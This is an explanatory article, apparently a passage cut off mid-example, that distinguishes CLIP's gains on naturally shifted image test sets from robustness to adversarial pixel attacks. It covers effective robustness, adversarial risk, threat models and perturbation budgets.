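# Robustness to Distribution Shift and Robustness to Attack: Why Gains in One Are Mistaken for the Other

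## Background: CLIP, shifted test images and adversarial examples

In machine learning, robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs differ from the ones it learned from. Researchers in image recognition use the word for two properties. The first is how well a model does on pictures collected differently from its training pictures, such as drawings instead of photographs, or video frames. The second is how well it does when an attacker alters a picture, searching for the change that does the most damage. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, did far better than its predecessors on tests of the first property. Because both properties have the same name, people can easily assume that CLIP has the second as well.

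### Image classifiers and ImageNet

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a list, such as "banana" or "sea turtle". It receives the picture as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. During training, a learning algorithm runs the network on example pictures with known answers and shifts the weights a little each time to reduce the errors. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes in a primer that such a model is useful only if it also works on pictures outside its training data.

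Developers check this with a test set, a collection of labelled pictures kept out of training. The model's accuracy is the share of these pictures it labels correctly. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) spells out the assumption needed to predict future performance from accuracy, which is that the future pictures come from the same source as the test pictures or, in statistical terms, from the same distribution.

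ImageNet is the best-known collection of labelled pictures. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it contains 14,197,122 images sorted under 21,841 concepts. Most research uses a smaller part, which the organisers of a yearly competition fixed in 2012. It has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers found pictures by sending the class names to image search engines in several languages, then paid online workers to confirm that each picture showed what it should. They kept the test labels to themselves, so "ImageNet accuracy" normally means accuracy on the validation images.

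ImageNet is a collection of photographs by design. When Recht and colleagues repeated the collection procedure, they found that the instructions told workers to avoid drawings and paintings.

### How CLIP works

A classifier trained on ImageNet can only assign images to the dataset's 1,000 classes. To add a class, someone has to collect labelled pictures of it and train the classifier again. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) avoids this by learning from captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, mostly from the English Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 pairs for each word or phrase so that common subjects would not dominate the dataset.

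CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into a list of the same length, so both lists can be treated as points in a shared space. Training uses batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. Each image in a batch has one matching text and 32,767 that don't match, and the algorithm adjusts both encoders to move matching pairs closer together and mismatched ones further apart. This is called contrastive training because it contrasts right and wrong pairings. The team had first tried to train a network to produce each caption word by word, but it learned to recognise ImageNet's classes much more slowly. Picking the matching text is easier than writing it, and apparently still teaches the encoders enough to recognise those classes.

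The trained model can rate how well any text fits any picture, so it can be used as a classifier. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, gives the example of telling dogs from cats. The user writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", runs both through the text encoder, runs the picture through the image encoder, and picks the sentence whose encoding is closer to the picture's. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the user writes a thousand sentences. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled examples of the task and the model's weights don't change.

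The wording of these sentences, called prompts, affects accuracy. ImageNet has separate classes for the construction crane and the bird, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Captions on the internet are also rarely single words, so a full sentence is closer to the training data. For ImageNet, Radford and colleagues averaged across 80 prompts. With these prompts, the best CLIP model matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples. However, this "zero-shot" evaluation was not fully independent of the benchmark. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* lists as a limitation that the team repeatedly checked results on full validation sets while developing the model.

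### What "scale" means

People often attribute CLIP's success to its scale. Scale covers model size (the number of parameters), the amount of training data, and compute (the total arithmetic used in training). Because these three quantities tend to grow together, one word often stands for all of them, but one can grow without the others, as CLIP illustrates.

Radford and colleagues trained eight CLIP models, the largest using nearly a hundred times as much compute as the smallest. The largest model in one architecture family took 18 days to train on 592 graphics processors. All eight models trained on the same 400 million image-text pairs for the same number of passes, so comparing a small CLIP model with a large one can show the effect of model size and compute but not of the amount of data.

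CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in many ways at once. It was trained on roughly 300 times as many images, covering a far wider range of subjects, with captions instead of fixed labels, and it was never trained on ImageNet's own training set. Radford and colleagues leave open which of these differences explains its behaviour on unfamiliar images. CLIP was also not the largest vision model by every measure, since an earlier system had trained on 3.5 billion photographs from Instagram. The claim that scale made CLIP robust therefore can't be checked until "scale" and "robust" are defined.

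### A sketch of a banana and a doctored panda

A classifier that has learned to name bananas reliably from ImageNet's photographs may well misidentify a pencil sketch of one. A child would easily recognize the banana from its outline, but the sketch lacks the yellow color, the speckled skin and the fruit bowl.

A common explanation is that the network relied on features that happened to accompany the class in its training images. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, illustrate this with sea turtles and tortoises. People usually photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so the background helps tell them apart but misleads when a tortoise is in water. To measure the problem, they built ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketch-like images that matches ImageNet's validation set in size and categories.

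The move from photographs to sketches is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or first tested on and the data it is used on later. In a natural distribution shift, the new images are unmodified but collected in a different way, such as sketches, new photographs or video frames. A synthetic distribution shift is made by altering existing images, for example by adding noise or blur.

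Whether an image counts as shifted depends on what the model was trained on. Sketches are shifted for an ImageNet classifier because the people who built ImageNet excluded drawings. They are presumably much less so for CLIP, whose training pairs came from all over the internet. But the handwritten digits in MNIST are shifted for CLIP. When the CLIP team searched the training data, they found almost no images resembling them. Zero-shot CLIP reaches only 88% accuracy on MNIST, which is worse than a very simple statistical model working on the raw pixels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* concludes that CLIP does little about the brittleness of deep learning and mostly relies on a training set so varied that few things fall outside it.

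The other kind of failure starts with a picture the classifier labels correctly, such as a photograph of a panda. Someone who has the network's weights works out, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would push the output away from "panda", then changes each pixel very slightly in that direction. The picture looks the same to a person, but the network labels it "gibbon". A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example. In this one, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), each pixel changed by about the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can record. Later surveys, such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reprint the example.

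Such small changes can matter because the attacker chooses them all to push the network's output the same way, so their tiny effects add up over a great many pixels. Random changes mostly cancel out. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the two on handwritten digits. A network still classified about half the digits correctly when random noise made them hardly readable to people. The networks classified none correctly when the digits were altered by far smaller changes computed for the network being tested.

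The two failures differ in where the picture comes from. Whoever drew the banana had no particular classifier in mind, and every model tested on ImageNet-Sketch gets the same drawings, so its score is an average over pictures fixed in advance. Somebody computed the doctored panda from one network's weights, and if the owner replaces that network, the attacker can start over on the new one. An attacker looks for the picture that the network handles worst among those the attacker is able to make.

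### Two lines of research

The 2013 paper "Intriguing properties of neural networks", by Szegedy and colleagues, began the study of adversarial examples in deep networks and introduced the term. For every image they tried, the researchers used an optimisation procedure to find a tiny change that made a network misclassify it. They had expected a good classifier to ignore such changes, since a tiny change cannot turn one object into another. AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, labelled a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after they were altered this way. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

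A year later Goodfellow and colleagues published the method behind the panda, which let researchers make adversarial examples quickly. They called classifiers with excellent test scores a "Potemkin village", a façade that holds up on naturally occurring data but fails at points that such data almost never reach. A long contest between new attacks and new defences followed. Research continues, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also introduces the subject with a panda and reviews a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations.

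Wang and colleagues trace research on distribution shift to work on biased samples in the econometrics of the 1970s. For ImageNet, the key result came in 2019, when Recht and colleagues published a new test set that they had built by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures uploaded to the same photo-sharing site at around the same time and gave the same instructions to the same kind of paid worker. The standard models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new set. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, even though researchers had spent years tuning their models against the same 50,000 images, because the models kept almost exactly the same ranking on the new set and the better ones lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to small differences in which pictures the workers had accepted. The new pictures were ordinary photographs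 of the same kinds of things, and no attacker was involved.

Other test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch, appeared at about the same time. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) then compared many existing models on several natural shifts and argued for treating these separately from synthetic ones. According to the CLIP team, the paper counted adversarial attacks as synthetic shifts, since an attacker also alters existing images. It is cleaner to keep attacks separate, because a tester can blur a set of pictures once and use it on every model, whereas an attacker computes new changes for the model being attacked. The name of one natural test set, ImageNet Adversarial, can mislead, since its images are unmodified like those in the other natural sets.

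The CLIP team used seven of these natural test sets, and OpenAI announced that the model closed the "robustness gap" by up to 75%. None of the seven contains images computed to fool CLIP, so this large improvement does not directly measure robustness to attack. Readers might still extend the result to attacks because a model that recognises a banana in a photograph, a sketch and a blurry video frame has presumably learned more about bananas than the texture of their skin. It seems reasonable to expect that such a model would be harder to fool by altering pixels.

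## Effective robustness and what CLIP gained on natural shifts

Whether CLIP's gain on natural shifts should carry over to attacks depends partly on what kind of gain it is, and accuracy on shifted images alone can't show that. This accuracy measures average-case robustness, because it is averaged over images chosen without regard to the model being tested. A model may score well on ImageNet-Sketch because switching from photographs to drawings lowers its accuracy only a little, or because it is a better classifier overall.

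### Controlling for ordinary accuracy

Taori and colleagues explain the problem with two invented models. One scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The 90% model is one point more accurate on the shifted set, but it lost 14 points to the shift while the other lost only 5. Taori and colleagues would therefore call the 80% model more robust. Someone who wants the most correct answers should still pick the 90% model, so the more robust model is not always the better choice.

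Comparing the drops in accuracy instead of the accuracies themselves can also mislead. More accurate models tend to lose slightly less on ImageNetV2, the replacement test set that Recht and colleagues collected, so a small drop may only reflect high standard accuracy. A fair comparison needs an estimate of what an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would score on the shifted set.

To get one, Taori and colleagues took 78 standard models, meaning models trained on ImageNet's usual training set with no special attempt at robustness. They plotted each model's accuracy on ImageNet against its accuracy on ImageNetV2, and the points fell almost exactly on a line. That line gives a baseline function, β, which turns a standard accuracy into an expected accuracy on the shifted set. The effective robustness of a model f is whatever it scores above that expectation:

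ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. An ordinary model has a ρ of about zero, however accurate it is.

The line is straight only on stretched axes. In place of an accuracy x, each axis shows its logit, ln(x/(1−x)), which is the natural logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong answer. Going from 50% to 51% hardly changes that ratio, while going from 98% to 99% doubles it, so the logit gives improvements near the top the weight they deserve. It also keeps the baseline from ever predicting more than 100%. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the baseline out as

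β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

where expit is the inverse of the logit and turns the result back into an accuracy. Linear regression on the standard models supplies the slope w and the intercept b.

This example calculation uses the two invented models, with w = 0.9 and b = −0.5 chosen for illustration rather than taken from a real test set.

- For the model with 80% standard accuracy, logit(0.80) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.5 gives about 0.748, and expit(0.748) ≈ 0.679. The baseline is 67.9%, the model scored 75%, and its effective robustness is +7.1 points.
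- For the model with 90% standard accuracy, logit(0.90) = ln 9 ≈ 2.197. The same steps give about 1.478, and expit(1.478) ≈ 0.814. The baseline is 81.4%, the model scored 76%, and its effective robustness is −5.4 points.

So the model with the higher shifted accuracy did worse on the shifted data than an ordinary model with the same in-distribution accuracy would have, at least under these coefficients.

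Effective robustness can also mislead when read alone, because a change to a model can raise ρ while making the model worse at everything. Taori and colleagues therefore define a companion measure, relative robustness. If f′ is a model made from f by some robustness technique, then

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

which is the plain change in shifted accuracy. A useful technique should make both numbers positive. One of their models shows why. It is a ResNet-50 trained with out-of-focus blur, and its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is +1.3 points, against −0.8 for an ordinary ResNet-50. But it labels only 31.9% of the original ImageNet pictures correctly, where the ordinary network manages 76.1%. Nobody would want it, and its relative robustness is heavily negative.

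### What 204 models had in common

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* applies these measures to 204 existing ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, for a total of about a billion predictions. The models include the 78 standard models and 30 trained on much more data than the usual training set. Most of the rest use a technique meant to make them robust, such as training on distorted images. The conditions include seven natural shifts as well as noise, blur, simulated weather and attacks.

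Two of the natural shifts come from video. For each selected frame, the tester scores the model on whichever surrounding frame it handles worst. These two tests therefore include a small worst-case search, while the other natural shifts measure only average performance. The search covers about twenty recorded frames rather than computed changes to an image.

Standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy well. The fitted line explained 100% of the variation (after rounding) for ImageNetV2 and 95% for ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles and against varied backgrounds. It explained only 83% for one of the video sets, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so a perfectly robust classifier should too, but every standard model did worse on ImageNetV2.

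Most robustness techniques did little to improve robustness to natural shifts, and scores on synthetic shifts were a poor predictor of effective robustness on natural ones. Training on larger and more diverse data helped most. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 had the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2, at 2.1 points. Networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images reached about 1.5 points.

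These gains are small for so much data, and a large training set didn't reliably produce them. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from an internal Google collection had a ρ of −0.2. Five BiT-M models, also from Google, were trained on the full ImageNet collection of more than 21,000 classes, and all five had a negative ρ.

Taori and colleagues then varied the amount of data directly by training networks on random fractions of the usual ImageNet training set, from a half down to a thirty-second. Accuracy fell as the data shrank, but the networks stayed on the same line, with effective robustness unchanged on ImageNetV2. Cutting the number of classes from 1,000 to 500, 250 and 125 had the same result. Random subsampling reduces the number of pictures without changing their mixture, so it separates quantity from variety, which usually grow together.

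However, every subset was smaller than ImageNet's full training set of 1.28 million images, and Taori and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of training data might start to matter once a model has nearly mastered the original distribution. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, far more than any of these subsets contained.

### CLIP against a ResNet-101

The simplest way to control for standard accuracy is to compare two models with equal accuracy. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford and colleagues compare the best zero-shot CLIP model with a ResNet-101 given standard training on ImageNet. Both score 76.2% on the ImageNet validation set.

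| Test set | What it contains | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The standard validation photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs gathered by the original procedure | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | Objects at odd angles and in varied settings | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
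| ImageNet-R | Art and other renditions of 200 classes | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

Since the two models have the same standard accuracy, β is the same for both, and the difference in their shifted accuracy equals the difference in their effective robustness, ρ. Taori and colleagues' testbed also includes a ResNet-101 with 76.2% accuracy, and its ρ on ImageNetV2 is 0.08 points, so CLIP's must be nearly 6. The highest ρ among the accurate models in the testbed was 2.1 points.

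Some rows of the table deserve more weight than others. ImageNetV2 is the mildest shift and the cleanest comparison, and CLIP's lead there is the smallest. CLIP's lead is largest on ImageNet-A, but those pictures were chosen because a ResNet-50 failed on them, and a ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same design. The ResNet-101's score of 2.7% is mostly a result of that selection. CLIP's leads on ObjectNet, sketches and renditions are also very large, and they can't be explained this way.

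### What "up to 75%" measures

OpenAI announced that CLIP closes the "robustness gap" by up to 75%, a figure that is easy to misread. The gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and its accuracy under distribution shift. Radford and colleagues average the shifted accuracy over seven test sets: the five shifted sets in the table and two made from video frames. They calculate ImageNet accuracy using only the classes that each shifted set contains, since choosing among 200 names is easier than choosing among 1,000.

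The 75% is therefore a share of a difference between two accuracies, not the share of shifted images that CLIP gets right or the share of a ResNet's errors that CLIP avoids. Its closeness to the 74.4 points on ImageNet-A is a coincidence. The figure is "up to" 75% because all eight CLIP models narrowed the gap, but some narrowed it by less.

Two of the test sets use all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the table is enough to work out their gaps. On ImageNetV2 the ResNet-101 loses 11.9 points and CLIP loses 6.1, so CLIP closes about half the gap. On ImageNet-Sketch the loss shrinks from 51.0 points to 16.0, which closes about 69% of it. (OpenAI's announcement names the ResNet-50 as the model that CLIP matches on ImageNet, while the paper's set-by-set comparison uses the ResNet-101. Both have an accuracy of about 76%, so little depends on this.)

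A modest part of CLIP's advantage comes from letting users choose the labels. The video sets have broad categories such as "person", which ImageNet lacks. To score an ordinary ImageNet model on them, a tester has to count predictions of "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as "person". CLIP's user can write "person" directly. Radford and colleagues found that writing the class names for each test set raised average effective robustness by 5 points, with most of the gain on a few sets. This gain has little to do with how well the image encoder handles unfamiliar pictures.

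### The gain fades when CLIP studies for ImageNet

OpenAI explained CLIP's results by saying that ordinary models "cheat", like a student who prepares for an exam by going over past ones. They learn patterns that are particular to ImageNet and fail elsewhere. CLIP never trained on ImageNet, so it had no chance to learn them.

Radford and colleagues tested this by fitting a logistic regression classifier to the outputs of CLIP's unchanged image encoder on ImageNet's training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they equated to about three years of progress in the field. Average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly. It fell most on ImageNet-R (4.7 points), followed by ObjectNet (3.8), ImageNet Sketch (2.8) and ImageNet-A (1.9). Accuracy clearly improved only on ImageNetV2, whose images were collected in the same way as ImageNet's.

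Effective robustness almost vanished because the adapted model's higher ImageNet accuracy raised the baseline β(acc₁), while the model labelled only nearly as many sketches correctly as before. Radford and colleagues also tested intermediate cases, giving the classifier from 1 to 128 labelled examples per class, and effective robustness fell steadily as the number of examples increased. At 16 examples per class, the adapted classifier matched zero-shot CLIP's ImageNet accuracy but was noticeably less robust.

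That last comparison fits the exam analogy, since the two classifiers have the same image encoder and the same standard accuracy, but the one trained on ImageNet is less accurate on other test sets. The fully adapted model's result is harder to interpret because its lower ρ mostly reflects a higher ImageNet score, and a user who expects ordinary photographs would be right to prefer it.

### Five candidate causes

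*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examines five possible causes of CLIP's gains: training set size, the kind of images in the training set, captions in training, written prompts at test time, and contrastive training.

Captions were the most popular explanation for the robustness gains, because the first models with large gains were also the first big ones to learn from text. To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed the same images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they traced 463,622 of its training images back to their original titles, descriptions and tags. They then trained one network on the captions, using CLIP's method, and another on the labels as an ordinary classifier. On most of the shifted test sets, the two kinds of model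 followed the same line, and neither came near the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text encoder raised accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping CLIP-like data but removing nearly all the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP training does produce robust models. They trained a network on the pictures alone, teaching it to match two altered copies of the same image. For labels, they searched the captions for ImageNet class names and kept the 1.7 million pictures whose captions contained exactly one. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Its effective robustness was also about the same.

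Prompts did not explain CLIP's effective robustness. In more than a hundred trials with different templates, synonyms and even random words around the class name, some variations increased effective robustness by making the model less accurate. A classifier that guesses at random loses no accuracy under distribution shift, and mixing random guesses into CLIP's answers produced the same apparent gain. Contrastive training did not explain the robustness either, since several contrastive methods applied to ImageNet images gave little or no effective robustness.

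The remaining explanation for CLIP's robustness was its training distribution, meaning which images the model sees. *Quality Not Quantity*, by Nguyen and colleagues (2022), followed up by training CLIP models on several public sources of captioned images, separately and mixed. No source was best on every shift, and models trained on a mix tended to be less robust than those trained on the best source in it.

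Fang and colleagues make a strong case that captions don't explain CLIP's robustness, because they held the images fixed. Their case against training-set size is weaker, because it relies on earlier subsampling experiments, including those of Taori and colleagues, that don't reach anywhere near CLIP's size. They also attribute the gain to a more diverse distribution, but replacing ImageNet with YFCC changes many things besides diversity, such as who picked the pictures and why. The experiments establish that the choice of images matters a great deal. It is still fairly unclear which property of the images produces the gain, though Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that variety alone doesn't.

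Larger models trained on more data make fewer mistakes on shifted images. *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language Image Learning* (2023) reports that average error on five shifted ImageNet sets falls steadily as training compute grows, both for OpenAI's models and for open copies of them. But error on ImageNet itself also falls, and a model that improves on both may only be moving along the line. This is good evidence for positive relative robustness, but it doesn't show whether effective robustness has improved.

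The open copies also show how uneven the improvement can be. LAION, an organisation that publishes open image-text datasets, trained a model called OpenCLIP G/14 on about two billion image-text pairs, five times as many as OpenAI used. According to LAION's *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP*, it scores 80.1% on ImageNet, 73.6% on ImageNetV2, 68.9% on sketches and 92.1% on renditions, all better than OpenAI's best CLIP. On ImageNet-A it scores 69.3%, which is 8 points worse, though some of that may be because LAION tested it on smaller images. On MNIST's handwritten digits it scores 71.6%, slightly below LAION's smaller H/14 model and well below OpenAI's 88%, which was already poor. This suggests that accuracy depends on more than the quantity of training data.

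### Had CLIP already seen the test images?

A model trained on 400 million pictures from the internet may have trained on some of the test pictures. In the worst case, it would have memorised the answers, and its score would not measure robustness.

Radford and colleagues tested whether near-copies of test images in the training data had inflated CLIP's accuracy on 35 datasets. They used a duplicate detector to find the copied images in each dataset, then compared CLIP's accuracy on the whole dataset with its accuracy without those images. The median overlap was 2.2%. Removing the duplicates rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the largest inflation they found was 0.6 points, on a dataset of bird photographs. One dataset of places had an overlap of 21.5%, but this raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, probably because the captions of the copied pictures often didn't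 include the location.

They point out two weaknesses in this check. Nobody can verify how many duplicates the detector missed among 400 million images. The copied images may also be easier or harder than the rest, which could hide an effect of duplication. For example, many of the "duplicates" in one video dataset were completely black frames.

The shifted ImageNet sets may be more likely than most test sets to have images duplicated in training data, since drawings and artworks circulate widely online. The supplement to *Reproducible Scaling Laws* (2023) reports that around 1% of test images overall had a duplicate in LAION-400M, an open dataset the same size as OpenAI's, compared with 3.80% for ImageNet-R and 5.15% for ImageNet-Sketch. If OpenAI's data contained as many of the sketches, and CLIP would have got every one of them wrong without having seen it, duplicates would account for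 about 5 points of CLIP's 35-point lead on ImageNet-Sketch. Duplication is even less of a concern for ObjectNet, where CLIP leads by almost 40 points, because its pictures did not exist when OpenAI assembled the training data.

Copied test images therefore explain little of CLIP's gain. Training on similar images probably explains much more. Removing exact duplicates of test sketches of bananas, for example, can still leave plenty of other banana sketches in the training data. This fits both Fang and colleagues' finding that the choice of training images determines how robust the model is and CLIP's poor results on handwritten digits. It also makes it slightly odd to call CLIP "robust to the shift from photographs to sketches", since it very likely trained on both.

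### Is ImageNet a fair baseline?

Shi and colleagues object to effective robustness as a measure. It compares a model's accuracy under distribution shift with the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score, and that prediction is based on models trained on ImageNet. ImageNet matches the training distribution of those models but not CLIP's.

Shi and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 trained on YFCC, all tested on ImageNetV2. When they used ImageNet as the standard test set, the YFCC models were generally above the ImageNet models' trend line and so looked more robust. When they used held-out YFCC pictures instead, the ImageNet models looked more robust, even though the models and their ImageNetV2 scores were the same. A model tends to do relatively badly on a standard test set that doesn't match its training data. This lowers the accuracy expected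 of it on the shifted set, so an unremarkable score there counts as effective robustness.

Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both standard test sets at once:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

where x and y are a model's accuracies on the two sets. The fitted line becomes a plane, and effective robustness is the height of a model above it. Shi and colleagues first tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, with 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, on ImageNet or on a mixture. Judged by CIFAR-10 accuracy alone, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points on a shifted version of the test set. With both standard sets in the baseline it was 0.6. They report that the gains of zero-shot CLIP-like models also diminish under the new measure.

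This changes how we might interpret the results when Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet. CLIP was no longer at a disadvantage from being tested on a dataset it hadn't been trained on. Its ImageNet accuracy rose, which raised the accuracy expected of it under shift, and its effective robustness nearly disappeared. This is roughly what we would expect from Shi and colleagues' account.

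The objection has limits. Shi and colleagues labeled their YFCC test pictures automatically, by matching captions to class names, so that test set is noisier than ImageNet. They fitted their baselines to models trained on about 15 million pairs, and outsiders can't draw a matching test set for the original CLIP because OpenAI has kept its training data private. The choice of baseline also doesn't change the raw scores. CLIP labels 60% of the sketches correctly and a ResNet-101 labels 25%, so CLIP is the better choice for classifying sketches. But the objection undermines the inference from a high ρ to general robustness, because the model may instead do well on a different set of subjects.

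Researchers have been slow to change how they evaluate CLIP. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still takes ImageNet as the reference distribution for CLIP and counts ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A as shifts away from it. *CLIMP* (2026), which replaces CLIP's image encoder with a newer design, Mamba, reports an average accuracy of 35.2% on five such sets, 2 points above the best conventional encoder in the comparison. On one of the five, its models also beat a CLIP model trained on a dataset 167 times larger, which the paper takes as direct evidence that architecture can outweigh the amount of data. It may be right about that test set, but the scores are plain accuracies, and Taori and colleagues' two hypothetical models show that a difference of a point or two in plain accuracy may have little to do with robustness.

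## Worst-case robustness and the attacker who adapts

Effective robustness compares accuracies on fixed test sets. An attacker computes new images for each model, so robustness to attack needs its own definition, and it has proved much harder to measure.

### Adversarial risk

Researchers score a single answer with a loss, L(θ, x, y). It is small when a model with weights θ gives the input x its correct label y, and large when it doesn't. The ordinary risk of a model is its average loss over inputs from some distribution D. Under a distribution shift the formula stays the same, but the inputs come from another distribution, D′:

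R(θ) = E[ L(θ, x, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D′

E is the expected value, the average over the distribution. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R is the error rate on shifted data, which equals one minus the shifted accuracy acc₂.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this average. They fix a set S of allowed changes and define adversarial risk as

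A(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D

The inner part of the formula gives the highest loss that any allowed change δ can cause on one picture. The outer part averages this loss over all pictures. With the 0-or-1 loss, a picture counts as an error if even one allowed change makes the model get it wrong.

In R, D′ is chosen without regard to the weights θ, whereas the maximum in A depends on θ, so the attacker chooses δ after seeing the weights. Nobody can publish the worst-case images in advance as a test set, because they are the worst only for the model they were computed from.

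The adversarial risk A is only partly a worst-case measure, because it still averages over pictures. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) compares it with a stricter quantity, the highest loss on any input that the distribution can produce. To find that, a tester would have to search all possible inputs and know the right label for each, but labelling inputs is the very task the model is built to perform. Adversarial risk avoids this problem by staying close to pictures that already have labels. If the allowed changes are small enough, a picture of a panda still shows a panda, and the old label still applies. However, a low adversarial risk guarantees nothing about a photograph far from all the tested ones.

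### Threat models and perturbation budgets

The set S is part of a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they have. For images, S usually contains every change up to a maximum size ε, called the perturbation budget.

A common budget is 8/255. An image file normally stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, giving the brightness of red, green and blue, and researchers divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets the attacker change every number in the image at once, each by up to 8 in either direction on the original scale. A red value of 100, for example, can become anything from 92 to 108.

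This budget limits the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the picture. An ℓ2 budget instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two allow different attacks. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for these pictures. But an attacker with that ℓ2 budget can change a single number by 0.5, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget allows.

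For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm and the radius as part of what "robust" means. The choice of norm makes a large difference. *Auto-ART* (2026) retested ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, under several norms. On average, a model's worst result across the norms was 23.5 points below its result under ℓ∞ alone.

The size of the budget matters just as much, and *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposes plotting accuracy as a function of ε instead of reporting it at a single value. Some values of ε are too large to be meaningful. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, which no classifier can label, so the 70% only showed that the attack was weak.

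Threat models also specify what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers. A transfer attack uses examples computed on a different model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that any convincing threat model should at least give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the model. They also object to artificial limits on computing power. If an attack takes ten seconds on one defence and one second on another, but succeeds equally often, they count the two defences as equally robust.

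Small changes in pixel values are a convenient model of an attack, but real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to these. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues observe in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) that a malicious program doesn't have to resemble a harmless one as long as it gets past the detector, and that someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the picture. A model with good robust accuracy against pixel changes of up to 8/255 may have no protection against either tactic.

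### Projected gradient descent on three pixels

The usual way to search S for the most damaging change is projected gradient descent (PGD). A toy classifier with only three pixels is enough to show how it works. The classifier computes a score

s(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.85

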